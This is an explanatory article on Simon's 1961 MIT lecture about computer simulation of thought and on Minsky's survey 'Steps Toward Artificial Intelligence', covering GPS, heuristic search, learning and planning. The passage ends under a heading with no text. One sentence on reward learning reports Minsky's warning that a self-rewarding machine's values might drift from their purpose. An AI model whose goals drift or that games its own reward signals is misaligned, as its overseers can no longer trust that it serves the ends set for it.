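# Marvin Minsky's remarks on machine intelligence at the 1961 MIT lectures

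## What were the 1961 MIT lectures, and why was Minsky a discussant?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist, and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, the attempt to make machines do things that seem to require intelligence in people. In the spring of 1961 he was 33 and worked in the mathematics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT turned a hundred that year, and its School of Industrial Management marked the occasion with a series of lectures on computers. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke on 22 March about using computer programs to simulate human thinking. The organizers invited Minsky and the psychologist George Miller to respond to him.

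### The series

The magazine Computers and Automation (1961) printed the whole programme in its April issue. The theme was "Management and the Computer of the Future", and a grant from IBM helped pay for the lectures. The School had asked eight speakers to consider what computers could and could not do in activities related to management, and the topics included university teaching and the library of the year 2000. Every session had a chair and two discussants.

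The title announced for 22 March was "Computer Simulation of Human Thinking and Problem Solving". Simon came from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where he was associate dean of the Graduate School of Industrial Administration. Miller came from Harvard's psychology department, and Minsky already worked at MIT. Sidney Alexander, a professor in MIT's School of Industrial Management, was to preside.

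Alan Perlis, also of Carnegie, had opened the series on 9 March with a talk on computers in education, and Jay Forrester of MIT followed on managerial decisions as a feedback system. The speakers after Simon were John Kemeny on libraries, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow on scientists and decision making, George Brown on programs for describing complex processes, Nicholas Metropolis on computer design, and John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories on what computers can do better. The scheduled discussants included senior figures such as Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for Snow's lecture and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for Pierce's.

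Computers were still scarce, so all this was a little exotic. In an article based on his talk, published in the same issue of Computers and Automation, Perlis counted just over 100 computers in American universities, up from fewer than 25 in 1955. The issue also carried an article by Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell with the same title as Simon's lecture.

### From the lecture hall to the book

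MIT promised from the start to publish the lectures and discussions in full. Martin Greenberger edited the resulting book, *Management and the Computer of the Future* (1962), which M.I.T. Press and Wiley published jointly. It has 340 pages plus front matter. According to a reader's blog post, *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), the talks and audience questions were recorded, and the book grew out of the transcripts.

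The same book also appeared as Greenberger's *Computers and the World of the Future* (1965). Library cataloguers give that date with a 1962 copyright, while the Computer History Museum, which owns a copy of the retitled paperback, dates it to 1962. The cataloguers agree that the hardcover with "Management" in its title came first. They also list the same number of pages for both versions, including 26 pages of front matter, so the paperback looks like a reissue under a broader name rather than a revision. The broader name was reasonable because several of the lectures had strayed far from management.

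The announced programme and the printed book differ in places. For 16 May, the April announcement listed Metropolis as speaking on trends in computer design, with Gene Amdahl of IBM and John McCarthy of MIT as discussants. But in *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*, McCarthy (1984) recalled giving a lecture himself on time-sharing, which lets each user at a terminal behave as though he had the whole computer. He named Amdahl and John Mauchly, one of the inventors of the stored-program computer, as his discussants, and cited his own chapter in the Greenberger volume. Most likely, Metropolis dropped out and McCarthy became the speaker, with Mauchly replacing him as discussant. Amdahl's presence in both versions supports this.

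So the April programme is excellent evidence of whom MIT invited, but slightly weaker evidence of who spoke. There is no sign of a similar change on 22 March.

The volume is still hard to access. HathiTrust, the shared digital library of American universities, lets readers search its three scans of *Management and the computer of the future* but not read them. Minsky also did little to publicize his remarks, which are missing from his own list, *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, though it includes a microscope patent and a complaint about NASA.

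### Minsky in March 1961

Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* names Minsky as one of the four main organizers of the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that defined artificial intelligence as a subject. Around 1958 he and McCarthy started an artificial intelligence project at MIT. Minsky later told the Academy of Achievement that the project had no single director, and that when somebody came in with a question, whichever of the two was there that day said yes or no.

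Minsky worked on neural networks before he turned to programs of the kind Simon wrote. The first items on his list are an undergraduate thesis in topology and a 1952 report on the SNARC, a network of artificial nerve cells that strengthened its recently used pathways when it received a "reward". His 1954 doctoral thesis at Princeton was about learning in such networks. By December 1956 he was writing about "heuristic programs", and soon afterwards he described a geometry program whose steps he had carried out by hand. It proved Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles.

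In January 1961, Minsky published a long survey paper, "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" ("Steps" for short). The journal's guest editor had asked him to pull together a scattered literature and assess the state of the art. A companion bibliography of the field came out in March, the month of Simon's lecture. Minsky was the obvious person at MIT to comment on thinking machines.

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* is also the best place to learn the vocabulary that Minsky and Simon shared. Minsky begins with search. If a problem comes with a reliable test for a right answer, a machine can in principle solve it by trying every possible answer until one passes. In practice, this is hopeless for any interesting problem. Minsky put the number of move choices in a complete search of checkers at about 10^40, and in chess at about 10^120. He added that even a computer built from all the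 particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to complete the chess search, so faster hardware alone would not be enough.

Heuristics reduce the amount of searching. Minsky used the word for any method or trick that improves the efficiency of a problem-solving system. Even a crude heuristic helps. If a game offers ten moves at every turn, for example, looking six turns ahead means examining a million sequences. A rule of thumb that keeps only the three most promising moves at each turn cuts that to 729, though it will sometimes discard the winning move. Minsky thought this risk was often worth taking as long as performance improved overall. He required only that a successful heuristic program work well on a variety of problems, and accepted that it might fail on some.

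He also warned against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof". A method can be unreliable without being any help at all.

### The 1958 summer at RAND

Minsky knew Simon's programs more closely than he could have from the literature alone. In the summer of 1958, he and Simon taught at a training institute held at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California. Newell and Simon directed the institute and described it in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* (1958). Their staff included Minsky, Miller, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw, who had worked with them on their best-known programs. The students were 17 psychologists and three sociologists, and the aim was to get social scientists to use computers to study thought.

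The main session lasted three weeks, and the group spent part of the first half studying existing programs. One imitated a person guessing which of two events would come next, another found proofs in symbolic logic, and a third chose moves in chess. The participants learned IPL-IV, the language the RAND and Carnegie researchers had used for the logic and chess programs, and then split into teams to write their own programs for JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer. The staff privately thought this unrealistic, because in their experience graduate students needed a semester to learn that kind of programming. Several teams failed to finish in time, but Miller and Lyle Jones completed a program that put together a grammatical English sentence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky's theories of syntax.

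Other sessions covered research elsewhere, including work on random networks of nerve cells that organize themselves. This work was close to the subject of Minsky's doctorate, but Newell and Simon did not record who led the discussion.

The directors reported a strong consensus by the end that simulation had a promising future in psychology. They were describing their own institute to the council that had sponsored it, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. The report does show that the people on the 1961 platform knew one another's work well. Both discussants had taught alongside the speaker, in a course built largely around the speaker's methods. Miller had also sat with Simon on the small committee that organized the institute. The committee's staff man was Donald Marquis, and a Donald Marquis of the School of Industrial Management chaired the first of the 1961 lectures. The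 announcement gave no reasons for the choice of discussants, though the invitations for 22 March may have come about through these acquaintances.

### Two reasons to write the same program

Newell and Simon explained that "simulate", as RAND used the word, meant that the computer should accept the same inputs as a human subject in a laboratory and produce "approximately the same symbolic outputs". Besides a final answer, a program working on a logic problem can print the steps it tries, and a psychologist can compare them with what a person does on the same problem. Newell and Simon thought that the programs of 1957 already gave evidence of using processes "a good deal like those used by humans".

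This goal is different from making a machine that solves hard problems by whatever means work. In 1961 the two goals were easy to confuse because the same programs served both. A program that proved theorems with a few well-chosen rules of thumb was both a step toward machine intelligence and a possible theory of how a student proves theorems.

The two ambitions have different standards of success. Take a chess program that beats every human player by examining millions of positions a second. It is a triumph of engineering but fails as a simulation of human thinking, since no person plays that way. A much weaker program that overlooked the moves people overlook would be a better theory of how people think. An engineer tolerates mistakes in exchange for speed, while a psychologist needs the program to make the same mistakes people do.

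Minsky's definitions of "heuristic" and "heuristic program" are on the engineer's side of this line, since they refer to performance on problems, not to people. Simon's announced title put him on the other side, at least for that day. Whether or not anyone planned it, the discussants covered both sides, since Miller could judge the programs as psychology and Minsky could judge them as programs.

### What the programs could do

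By 1957, according to Newell and Simon, one computer had learned to recognize a simple pattern, another could find proofs of theorems in logic, and a third played "an amateurish game of chess".

Four years later, the kinds of accomplishment on the list had not changed much. Minsky imagined a visitor from another planet who hears of enormously powerful mechanical brains and goes looking for them, but finds only a few machines with any real claim to intellectual status. Some would be proving theorems "of rather undistinguished character". Others might be playing games such as checkers, sometimes beating their programmers, and some might be telling hand-printed letters apart. Each of these tasks also needed its own program.

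CBS made a television series with MIT for the centennial, called "Tomorrow". In one programme, which MIT still shows online, the actor David Wayne talks with the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner about machines that seem to think. It also features Shannon and Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a checkers program that improved with practice, and shows a computer generating the script of a Western.

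## What did Simon claim, and how did Minsky respond?

Simon claimed that a computer program could be a theory of how people think, and that he and Newell already had one that fitted some kinds of problem solving well. Minsky's response should be in Greenberger's volume, since MIT promised to print the discussions, but no open text of it has turned up. No later work that quotes it has turned up either, though one may well exist in the large literature on the two men. The same is true of Miller's comments, Simon's reply and any questions from the audience.

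Simon's side is better documented. His and Newell's article in Computers and Automation has a note that it was based on "a portion of a talk" at MIT on 22 March. It therefore preserves part of the lecture, probably reworked for print, but we can't tell how much he left out.

The article still reads like a talk in places. The two authors sometimes write "I", remind the audience of the CBS programme for MIT's centenary, and name Miller as somebody who could "put me straight" on children's speech. The trade magazine Datamation ran what seems to be the same article in June, with one of its puzzles drawn on the cover.

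### A program as a theory

Simon thought nobody needed to argue any longer about whether computers could simulate human thinking, because a dozen or more programs already did so to some extent. Besides playing chess and proving theorems, programs now composed music, balanced assembly lines, designed electric motors, memorized nonsense syllables and learned to read. He wanted to move on to what psychologists had learned from the programs.

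Simon first made some general assertions, which he held that existing programs had proved. He said that computers can manipulate symbols of any kind, not just numbers, and that by doing so they can perform tasks that require thinking and learning in people. He also said that the programs that do this are theories, "in a completely literal sense", of what goes on in people.

This last claim is the bold one. A physicist's theory is usually a set of equations, which one tests by working out what they predict. Simon's theory of problem solving was the program itself, and its predictions were its trace, the steps it took on a given problem. The test was to compare the trace with a protocol, a record of what a person says when asked to talk while solving the same problem. If the theory is right, the two should match.

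In *What Computers Can't Do*, a long attack on artificial intelligence research, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) reprinted part of a protocol from a person working on a logic problem. The person wants to use rule 8 but sees that it would destroy a letter he needs. He then looks for a way to "get rid of the horseshoe", the logician's sign for "if … then", but can't find one. Finally he thinks of applying rule 6 and perhaps rule 7 after it. Simon hoped to predict this kind of detail, including the false starts, because right answers alone wouldn't show that the program worked as people do.

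### How the General Problem Solver works

Simon said most about the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program he and Newell had written with Shaw. It was "general" in the modest sense that it accepted any problem that could be put into a certain form, and its methods didn't refer to any particular subject. Somebody still had to supply the rules of each subject, such as the rules of proof for a branch of mathematics, before GPS could solve problems in it.

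The form consists of objects, which describe situations, differences between objects, and operators, which are actions that change one object into another. GPS works by setting itself goals of three kinds, with a method for each:

- To transform object *a* into object *b*, it finds a difference between them and sets the goal of reducing that difference. If it succeeds, it looks for another difference.
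- To reduce a difference, it recalls an operator that is relevant to differences of that type, and sets the goal of applying it.
- To apply an operator, it checks whether the operator's conditions hold. If they don't, it sets the goal of transforming the present object into one for which they do, and then applies the operator.

The method for applying operators can lead back to the method for transforming objects, so a goal can produce a subgoal, which can produce its own subgoals. Simon and Newell called this reasoning about ends and means.

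Their main example was an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Everybody can paddle. On either bank, the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber. How can everybody get across?

In GPS's terms, the starting object has everybody on the near bank and the desired object has everybody on the far bank, so the difference is one of location. Boats are known from experience to reduce differences of location on water, so the operator is a boat trip. Its conditions are that the boat is on the same bank as its passengers, that it carries no more than two people, and that nobody gets eaten. After the first trip the boat is on the far bank, so getting it back becomes a new subgoal, and one of the people who crossed has to paddle it.

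Simon and Newell set the problem up in this way but didn't print a solution. The shortest one takes eleven crossings (M is a missionary, C a cannibal):

| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | CC | MMMC | CC |
| 2, back | C | MMMCC | C |
| 3, over | CC | MMM | CCC |
| 4, back | C | MMMC | CC |
| 5, over | MM | MC | MMCC |
| 6, back | MC | MMCC | MC |
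| 7, over | MM | CC | MMMC |
| 8, back | C | CCC | MMM |
| 9, over | CC | C | MMMCC |
| 10, back | C | CC | MMMC |
| 11, over | CC | nobody | MMMCCC |

Crossing 6 is awkward because two people have to go back, even though one could paddle the boat, and this seems to undo some of the progress. The only other safe move is to send both missionaries back, which cancels crossing 5. A problem solver that required every round trip to end with more people across would get stuck here. So reducing differences isn't quite enough by itself, and the program also has to do some searching. Simon and Newell reported that GPS had solved the puzzle after "some reorganization of the program", without any new types of goal or method.

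They were also adding a way of planning, which they thought necessary to explain their brighter subjects. To prove that cos²x + sin²x = tan x cot x, for example, GPS can first drop most of the detail and describe the left side as "an expression containing cos and sin" and the right side as "an expression containing tan and cot". It can then plan to eliminate cos and sin and introduce tan and cot. The plan works because the left side equals 1, by a standard identity, and 1 can be rewritten as tan x cot x, since cot x is 1/tan x.

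### How well did it match people?

GPS was a theory of how college students worked on the kinds of problems that Simon and Newell had tried. Simon and Newell claimed that whatever could be observed, such as the steps a student took and the things he said, would be substantially the same as what the program did. They did not claim that the students were conscious of every step, or that their thinking would look orderly to anybody, including themselves.

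They had two pieces of evidence. The protocols contained no sign of processes very different from those in GPS, though they conceded they might not know how to look for them. The trace and the protocol also often followed the same path for as long as several minutes, with the same subgoals and blind alleys.

It is hard to match somebody's mistakes for several minutes by luck, so this result deserves to be taken seriously. But the article doesn't include the number of subjects, how close a match had to be, or the number of cases where the match failed. Some of the traces also came from people working through the program by hand. Simon and Newell acknowledged that these tests wouldn't show much about thinking in general, since they had developed the program on similar tasks. The missionaries puzzle therefore mattered to them, because a man at CBS had suggested it after GPS existed and nobody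 had designed the program around it.

Dreyfus was unimpressed by such comparisons. He complained that in one case Newell and Simon had fallen back on an "ad hoc explanation" involving parallel processing, or carrying out several lines of work at once. When somebody asked Simon about this at MIT in 1968, he said he didn't believe parallel processing played a role in thinking and didn't remember ever having believed it.

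Dreyfus's deeper objection is that a rule can describe what people do even when they aren't following it. He borrowed an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve he needs is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Cyclists do something like this all the time without calculating it, and most have never heard of the rule.

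This is a good objection to many theories of skill. It is weaker against GPS on a logic problem, where the student says out loud that he wants to use rule 8. It gets stronger as the theory moves away from what people can report, and Simon took the theory a long way in that direction.

### Teaching GPS to talk

Simon next asked whether GPS might explain how infants learn to speak, a kind of thinking that seemed quite unlike solving puzzles.

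A child who fetches a ball when somebody says "ball" must have something in his brain that stands for the sound and is linked to whatever stands for the sight of a ball. To say the word, he also needs instructions for his tongue, lips and so on. Simon called the stored sound an auditory symbol and the stored instructions a motor symbol. The two don't resemble each other at all, so a child can't work out from the sound of "dog" where to put his tongue.

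The child can, however, make a noise and compare it with the word he remembers. If they differ, he changes the instructions and tries again. Pure trial and error would take too long, because he could make tens of thousands of sounds. But words consist of smaller units called phonemes, and a child has only a few hundred to try. Phonemes also have parts, such as the position of the tongue, and Simon guessed that a listener could tell only about half a dozen positions apart.

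A child needs far fewer tries to learn a word if he can correct one part at a time. In a made-up language with 40 sounds, there are 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible three-sound words, but a child who can tell which of his three sounds is wrong needs at most 40 tries for each, or 120 altogether. Simon called this factorization. It also explains why the three-hundredth word is easier to learn than the first, since by then the child has learned most of the sounds.

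In GPS's terms, the sounds are objects, the changes to the motor instructions are operators, and the child keeps reducing the difference between his own "dog" and his parents'. GPS would also need a way to find which differences are relevant, and Simon proposed treating this as another problem for GPS. The objects would be sets of differences, and the program would add, drop or alter differences until it had a good set, in which each difference called for only one or a few operators and each operator affected only one or a few differences.

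The scheme is ingenious, but it was only a sketch. Simon and Newell said that nobody had put it on a computer, so they couldn't tell how well it would work. They suggested that psychologists "embrace tentatively the hypothesis" that a child learning to talk and an adult solving a problem use the same processes, because one explanation is better than two. That seems reasonable as a plan for research, but it is weak evidence for GPS. Describing something in a theory's terms doesn't show that the theory is true of it, and Simon couldn't use his best test here, since an infant can't produce a protocol.

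This is quite restrained compared with some of Simon's earlier statements. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The article contains no predictions with a deadline like that.

### The discussants

Later in 1961, Miller said at an October meeting at Harvard that using computers to replace some human thinking was "a simple and innocent activity", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Miller Says Computers, Automation Don't Threaten to Dominate Society*. He compared computers to steam shovels, which save people from work they shouldn't have to do, and called the fear that machines would dominate society one of several "wonderful fantasies".

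He also said that computers manipulate symbols according to rules without dealing with their meanings, whereas human thought deals mainly with meanings. Even when a computer translates a language or composes music, he said, the symbols are "completely opaque" to it.

Simon would have agreed that computers manipulate symbols according to rules. The disagreement is over how much of thinking that description leaves out. If Miller was right, a program could match a protocol line by line and still miss the most important part. Simon's account of speech has the beginnings of an answer, because the child's symbol for the word "ball" is connected to his symbol for a ball he sees. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether that connection is enough to count as meaning.

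Miller was calming a general audience seven months after the lecture, so this should not be taken as his verdict on it. He was not opposed to computer models, and Dreyfus regularly criticized his 1960 book with Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, for that reason.

There is less evidence about Minsky. Simon and Newell mentioned him once, in a footnote that recommended "Steps" as an excellent survey of heuristic programs but noted that it emphasized "artificial intelligence" (their quotation marks) more than the simulation of human thought. So they saw him as a colleague with a somewhat different aim. Dreyfus cited the Greenberger volume for remarks by Shannon and by Walter Rosenblith of MIT, but for Minsky's views in 1961 he used a separate paper, "Descriptive Languages and Problem Solving", from a computer conference in Los Angeles seven weeks after Simon's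 lecture.

That paper doesn't show what Minsky said at MIT, but it does bear on a difficulty for programs like GPS. When GPS has to reduce a difference, it recalls a relevant operator. This is easy with one river and one boat. In a passage that Dreyfus quoted from a later reprint, Minsky considered how a program might judge relevance in more complicated cases. A logical approach would have to attach a condition about the state of the system to every proposition, which would become "overwhelmingly cumbersome" for complex systems. He thought the problem urgently needed a heuristic solution. Dreyfus replied that Minsky believed in such a solution "on sheer faith".

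## How do the remarks compare with "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence"?

Without the text of Minsky's remarks, nobody can tell which parts of "Steps" he repeated on 22 March, or what he softened for an audience interested in management. This section therefore compares "Steps" with Simon's claims, which is a reasonable substitute because the two men were discussing many of the same programs. Minsky's paper wasn't a reply to Simon, since the journal received it five months before the lecture.

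The remarks and "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" describe the same main difficulty, which is that interesting problems have far too many possible solutions to try one by one. Both present breaking one large search into several small ones as the best remedy. They differ on how much a program like GPS could do by itself, and on whether a program needs to think the way people do.

"Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" divides its subject into five problems: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Minsky took them roughly in the order that someone building a machine would run into them, because the methods for each soon need help from the next. He told the Academy of Achievement that the paper contained 15 or 20 things that had to be done, and that everybody who read it decided to work on them.

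### Search, and why small steps may teach nothing

A complete search of checkers or chess is hopeless, so a program needs some way to decide what to try next. Minsky pointed out that noticing which attempts come closer to success isn't enough. For example, a lock with a million combinations might have a meter that shows which of any two is better. If the good combinations are scattered at random, the meter doesn't help in choosing the next one to try. It helps only if similar combinations tend to get similar readings.

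Hill-climbing relies on this kind of similarity. The machine has adjustable settings and a score. It changes each setting slightly, tests which changes raise the score, moves in that direction and repeats until no change raises the score. The method's great advantage is that the work of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. Going from 10 settings to 20 roughly doubles the work for each step. If each setting has ten possible values, the same change increases an exhaustive search from 10^10 combinations to 10^20.

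Minsky thought that on really difficult problems, a hill-climber usually has more trouble finding any significant peak than avoiding getting stuck on a minor one. Many people thought minor peaks were the main obstacle to machine learning by this method. On these difficult problems, most small changes to a setting make no difference to the score, and the few that matter make a large one. The landscape is then mostly flat, with occasional cliffs, which he called the "mesa phenomenon". A machine that takes small steps on a mesa wanders and learns nothing, while one that takes steps large enough to leave the mesa is no longer really climbing.

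Computer programs are hard to improve one correction at a time, because a program with three mistakes usually fails as completely as one with ten. Minsky's example was an experiment by R. M. Friedberg, who tried to get a machine to write programs of 64 instructions for tasks such as combining two bits with a logical "and". The machine started with random instructions. Whenever a program worked, its instructions became more likely to appear in later attempts.

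Friedberg's machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg and two colleagues then made a series of improvements, after which it did only slightly worse than chance. They concluded that the mechanism could be a basis for a learning machine. Minsky disagreed, because he thought each improvement had only made the search more random. He wanted to see some results that were better than chance before arguing the point, which seems fair.

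Minsky doubted that hill-climbing or any other single mechanism would produce an efficient general problem solver. He thought an intelligent machine would probably need many methods, arranged in hierarchies.

### Recognizing the kind of problem

To choose among many methods, a machine must recognize what kind of problem it faces. Minsky judged ways of classifying problems by whether they helped the machine choose a method, writing that "distinctions which cannot be exploited are not worth recognizing".

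Most of his examples were about pictures. The simplest way to recognize a figure is to adjust it to a standard size and position and compare it with stored templates. This works for printed letters, but no template can represent the class of all figures with an even number of separate parts. Giving the machine a list of yes-or-no properties is more flexible. If the properties are "has straight sides", "is connected" and "contains a loop", a square is coded as 1, 1, 1 and a circle as 0, 1, 1.

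The machine can then treat each property as evidence. Suppose that O's and A's are equally common, that 90% of handwritten O's and 80% of A's contain a loop, and that 10% of O's and 90% of A's contain a straight line. A mark with a loop and no straight line scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as an O and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 as an A, so the machine should guess O. Minsky showed that a simple network could do this calculation and learn the percentages from experience.

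The multiplication is correct only if the properties are independent of one another within each class. Without that assumption, the network needs a separate unit for every combination of properties. There are 2^n combinations of n properties, so 30 properties would require more than a billion units.

A fixed list of properties is also poorly suited to a scene with several objects. Minsky thought a machine that can recognize a chair and a table should be able to report that a scene contains both. He wanted it to describe a scene by its parts and their relations, such as a rectangle containing a smaller rectangle on the left, which contains a circle above a triangle. The machine would apply the same procedure to each part, so a fixed set of techniques could describe a picture of any complexity. By contrast, he thought networks like Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, with simple connections made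 at random, could probably never learn to recognize figures "having two separated parts".

Minsky's own list of publications describes "Steps" as mapping out future research "with emphasis on symbolic descriptions". Simon, whose whole theory was about symbols, shared this emphasis.

### Learning, and who deserves the credit

Minsky's basic rule for learning was to try methods like those that have worked on similar problems. Pattern recognition has to come first, because a machine can't use this rule until it can tell which problems are similar. A chess player who remembered every position he had seen would rarely meet one again in the middle of a game. To use what he learned from an old game, he has to see that the new position resembles the old one in some way that matters.

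The simplest learning machines worked by reward. Suppose an animal can turn left or right, and *p* is its probability of turning right. Each time the trainer rewards a right turn, *p* moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If the fraction is a tenth, *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595. When the trainer dislikes the result, *p* moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. Minsky showed that this method averages past rewards, giving recent ones the most weight. A larger fraction makes learning faster but less reliable.

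He discussed this mathematics at length, then said he wasn't convinced that such methods should play a central role. He thought an intelligent learner should often be able to get something definite from one experience, such as a reason to reject a hypothesis.

His more serious doubt was about credit assignment. A program that wins a game of chess has made a vast number of internal decisions, some good and some bad, and the win doesn't show which were which. Minsky said that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works when the decisions are sufficiently independent, but that machines that work this way are weak problem solvers. When decisions depend on one another in a hierarchy, he said, learning would take a fantastically long time. He quoted Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

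Samuel's checkers program had an ingenious way around the difficulty. It judged a position by adding up features such as mobility and control of the center, each with its own weight. It could also judge the position by trying out moves and replies, scoring the positions they led to, and working backwards on the assumption that each player would choose what was best for himself.

If a position scored 3 at first but only 1 after the program looked ahead, the program had probably given too much weight to the features that raised the first score. It used the difference to correct the weights, so it could learn at every move without waiting for the end of the game. The method depends on the second score being more accurate than the first, which is plausible because the second takes the opponent's replies into account. Minsky considered this the outstanding game-playing program of the time and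 said it matched average human ability.

He also sketched a more general solution, in which a machine learns which signals tend to come before a reward and then treats those signals as rewards. It could then encourage itself for solving part of a problem, with no trainer present. Minsky warned that with this much autonomy, the machine's values might drift until they no longer served their purpose. He also suggested rewarding a machine for accurate predictions, with a bonus for novel ones, which might give it a sort of curiosity.

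None of this would work on very hard problems unless the machine had first practiced on easier ones. Friedberg's group had some real success only when they split a problem into parts and solved the parts in order. That experiment used no rewards.

### Planning

Minsky's best argument for planning is a short calculation. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, with 10 choices at each step. A blind search may need 10^20 trials. If the machine knows four evenly spaced intermediate goals, it can do five searches of four steps each instead. Each search needs at most 10^4 trials, so all five need at most 50,000. At a million trials a second, the blind search would take about three million years, and the five short searches would take a twentieth of a second.

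The saving is so large that even a machine that plans badly would benefit. Minsky imagined one that fails a million times before it finds a good set of goals, and said it would still save a factor of perhaps 10^10. If each failure takes 50,000 trials, the factor is about 2 × 10^9, which hardly weakens his point.

The spacing of the goals matters much more. If all four came in the first four steps, the last search would still have 16 steps and need up to 10^16 trials. The calculation shows that good intermediate goals can greatly shorten a search, but it doesn't show how to find them.

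Minsky suggested several ways to find intermediate goals. One was to solve a simplified version of the problem and use the solution as a plan. Mathematicians do this when they assume that all their limits exist, sketch a proof, and go back to make each step rigorous. Simon and Newell's plan for the trigonometric identity, which ignored everything except which functions appeared, is the same idea. Another was to test a proposed goal in a more familiar setting. A program looking for a geometry proof can measure a few drawings to check whether an intermediate statement seems true, and drop it if it doesn't. Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester had built a geometry program that did this, with excellent results.

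Minsky's most original suggestion was a table with a row and a column for each type of problem. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is a method that usually turns a problem of type *i* into one of type *j*. If that entry is empty, multiplying the table by itself shows whether two methods in succession would make that conversion. Repeated squaring finds longer chains, and ten multiplications are enough for chains of up to 1,024 methods.

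The entries are only predictions. If each step of a ten-step plan works nine times out of ten, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time. Minsky accepted this because even a poor plan is much better than none.

He considered GPS closely related to this scheme, since it also used a table to connect types of difference with methods for reducing them. In his example, GPS has to transform "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It first detects that S is on the wrong side and swaps the two halves. It then detects "implies" in place of "or" and uses a rule of logic to change "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q.

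How much searching this saves depends on how specific the table is. Minsky thought the differences GPS then used were too primitive for planning long chains of methods. He was more impressed by the proposal that GPS should look for better differences itself. He said people had long talked about getting a problem solver to improve itself, but this was perhaps the first specific proposal for doing it.

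### Induction, and machines that model themselves

A plan depends on predictions about what each method will do. In a game, the programmer can supply the rules, but in an unfamiliar environment the machine has to discover the regularities. This is the problem of induction, and Minsky noted that no method can solve it well in every possible universe.

Minsky thought the most promising approach was Ray Solomonoff's, which treats induction as the discovery of a grammar. Suppose a machine has learned that AB, AABB and AAABBB are good and that BA and ABB are bad. Each good string has some A's followed by the same number of B's, and the machine can use this simple rule to produce new strings, such as AAAABBBB, that it expects to be good too. Solomonoff also proposed predicting what comes next by using every program that would produce the data so far, with each program weighted, perhaps by its length.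 Minsky saw "obvious defects" in this, including that the answer might depend on the choice of computer.

A machine that can predict the result of an experiment without performing it must contain some sort of model of the world. If its own actions affect the world, the model has to include the machine. People use one set of ideas for physical objects and another for minds, because nobody has a good theory that unites them. Minsky concluded that an intelligent machine without such a theory would be in the same position. If asked what sort of being it was, it would consult its model and answer that it seemed to have a mind and a body. It might be reluctant to believe that it was just a machine.

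### Minsky's paper beside Simon's lecture

The closest agreement is on why dividing a large search into smaller ones saves effort. Simon and Newell let the child correct one sound at a time, and Minsky uses intermediate goals. In both cases the small searches add up, whereas the possibilities in the large search multiply.

"Steps" also shows that Simon's argument assumes the child has already solved the credit assignment problem, which here means working out which sound was wrong. If he knew only that the whole word was wrong, he would have to search through whole words, and there would be no reduction in search. Simon had some grounds for this assumption, since a child can hear his own voice and compare it with the word he remembers. But this makes learning to speak a favorable case, and one shouldn't expect the same reduction when a learner finds out only whether he succeeded.

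Simon made GPS the center of his theory and tried to extend it from puzzles to infant speech. Minsky gave it about one of the 23 pages in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", under planning. He also predicted that every "simple, unitary" idea of how to build an intelligent machine would fail at some modest level of difficulty. This prediction doesn't obviously apply to GPS, because GPS sets itself subgoals, and Minsky thought only methods that did something like this would extend to harder problems. But in his scheme, GPS would still need a good deal of help from pattern recognition and induction.

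The difference in aims shows most clearly in Minsky's defense of the Logic Theory program, an earlier program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that looked for proofs in logic. The logician Hao Wang had criticized it because other methods could prove the same theorems with far less computing, and would never miss a proof that existed. Minsky replied that its creators cared less about those theorems than about how to solve difficult problems in general. Wang's method couldn't use earlier results. It was also so effective on these theorems that Wang never had to decide when to give up on a line of attack, as he would have to with harder mathematics.

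Minsky's defense is that of an engineer. He concluded that a program for real mathematics would have to combine Wang's mathematical sophistication with the heuristics of Newell, Shaw and Simon. He didn't argue, as a psychologist could have, that the speed of Wang's method is irrelevant because students don't use it.

Minsky expected theories of human behavior and work on intelligent machines to stay close "for at least a few years", but he thought that in the long run researchers had to be prepared for good methods that didn't deliberately imitate people. After McCarthy left for Stanford, Minsky set out his MIT group's aims in *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the group programmed computers to deal directly with abstractions rather than "simulating hypothetical physiological structures". That rules out imitating nerve cells, but it doesn't reject Simon's approach, because GPS didn't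 imitate them either.

The idea of self-models may be the most awkward part of "Steps" for Simon, although Minsky didn't apply it to him. Minsky argued that when a person is asked why he made a decision, his answer has to come from his model of himself, which may be wrong. Simon's evidence came partly from what people said about their own thinking. His subjects talked while they worked, which is more reliable than asking them to explain afterwards, and he could check their words against the steps they took. But a student who says he is looking for a way to "get rid of the horseshoe" may be giving a tidy account of a process he can't observe.

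## What did Minsky expect of future machines, and how has it turned out?

Minsky expected intelligent machines to change the world, and in 1961 he thought they might surpass people within a lifetime. Machines have since done much more than his critics thought possible, but they took decades longer than he expected the one time he set something like a deadline. He was right that learning could guide search, but largely wrong about hill-climbing.

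### Forecasts with and without dates

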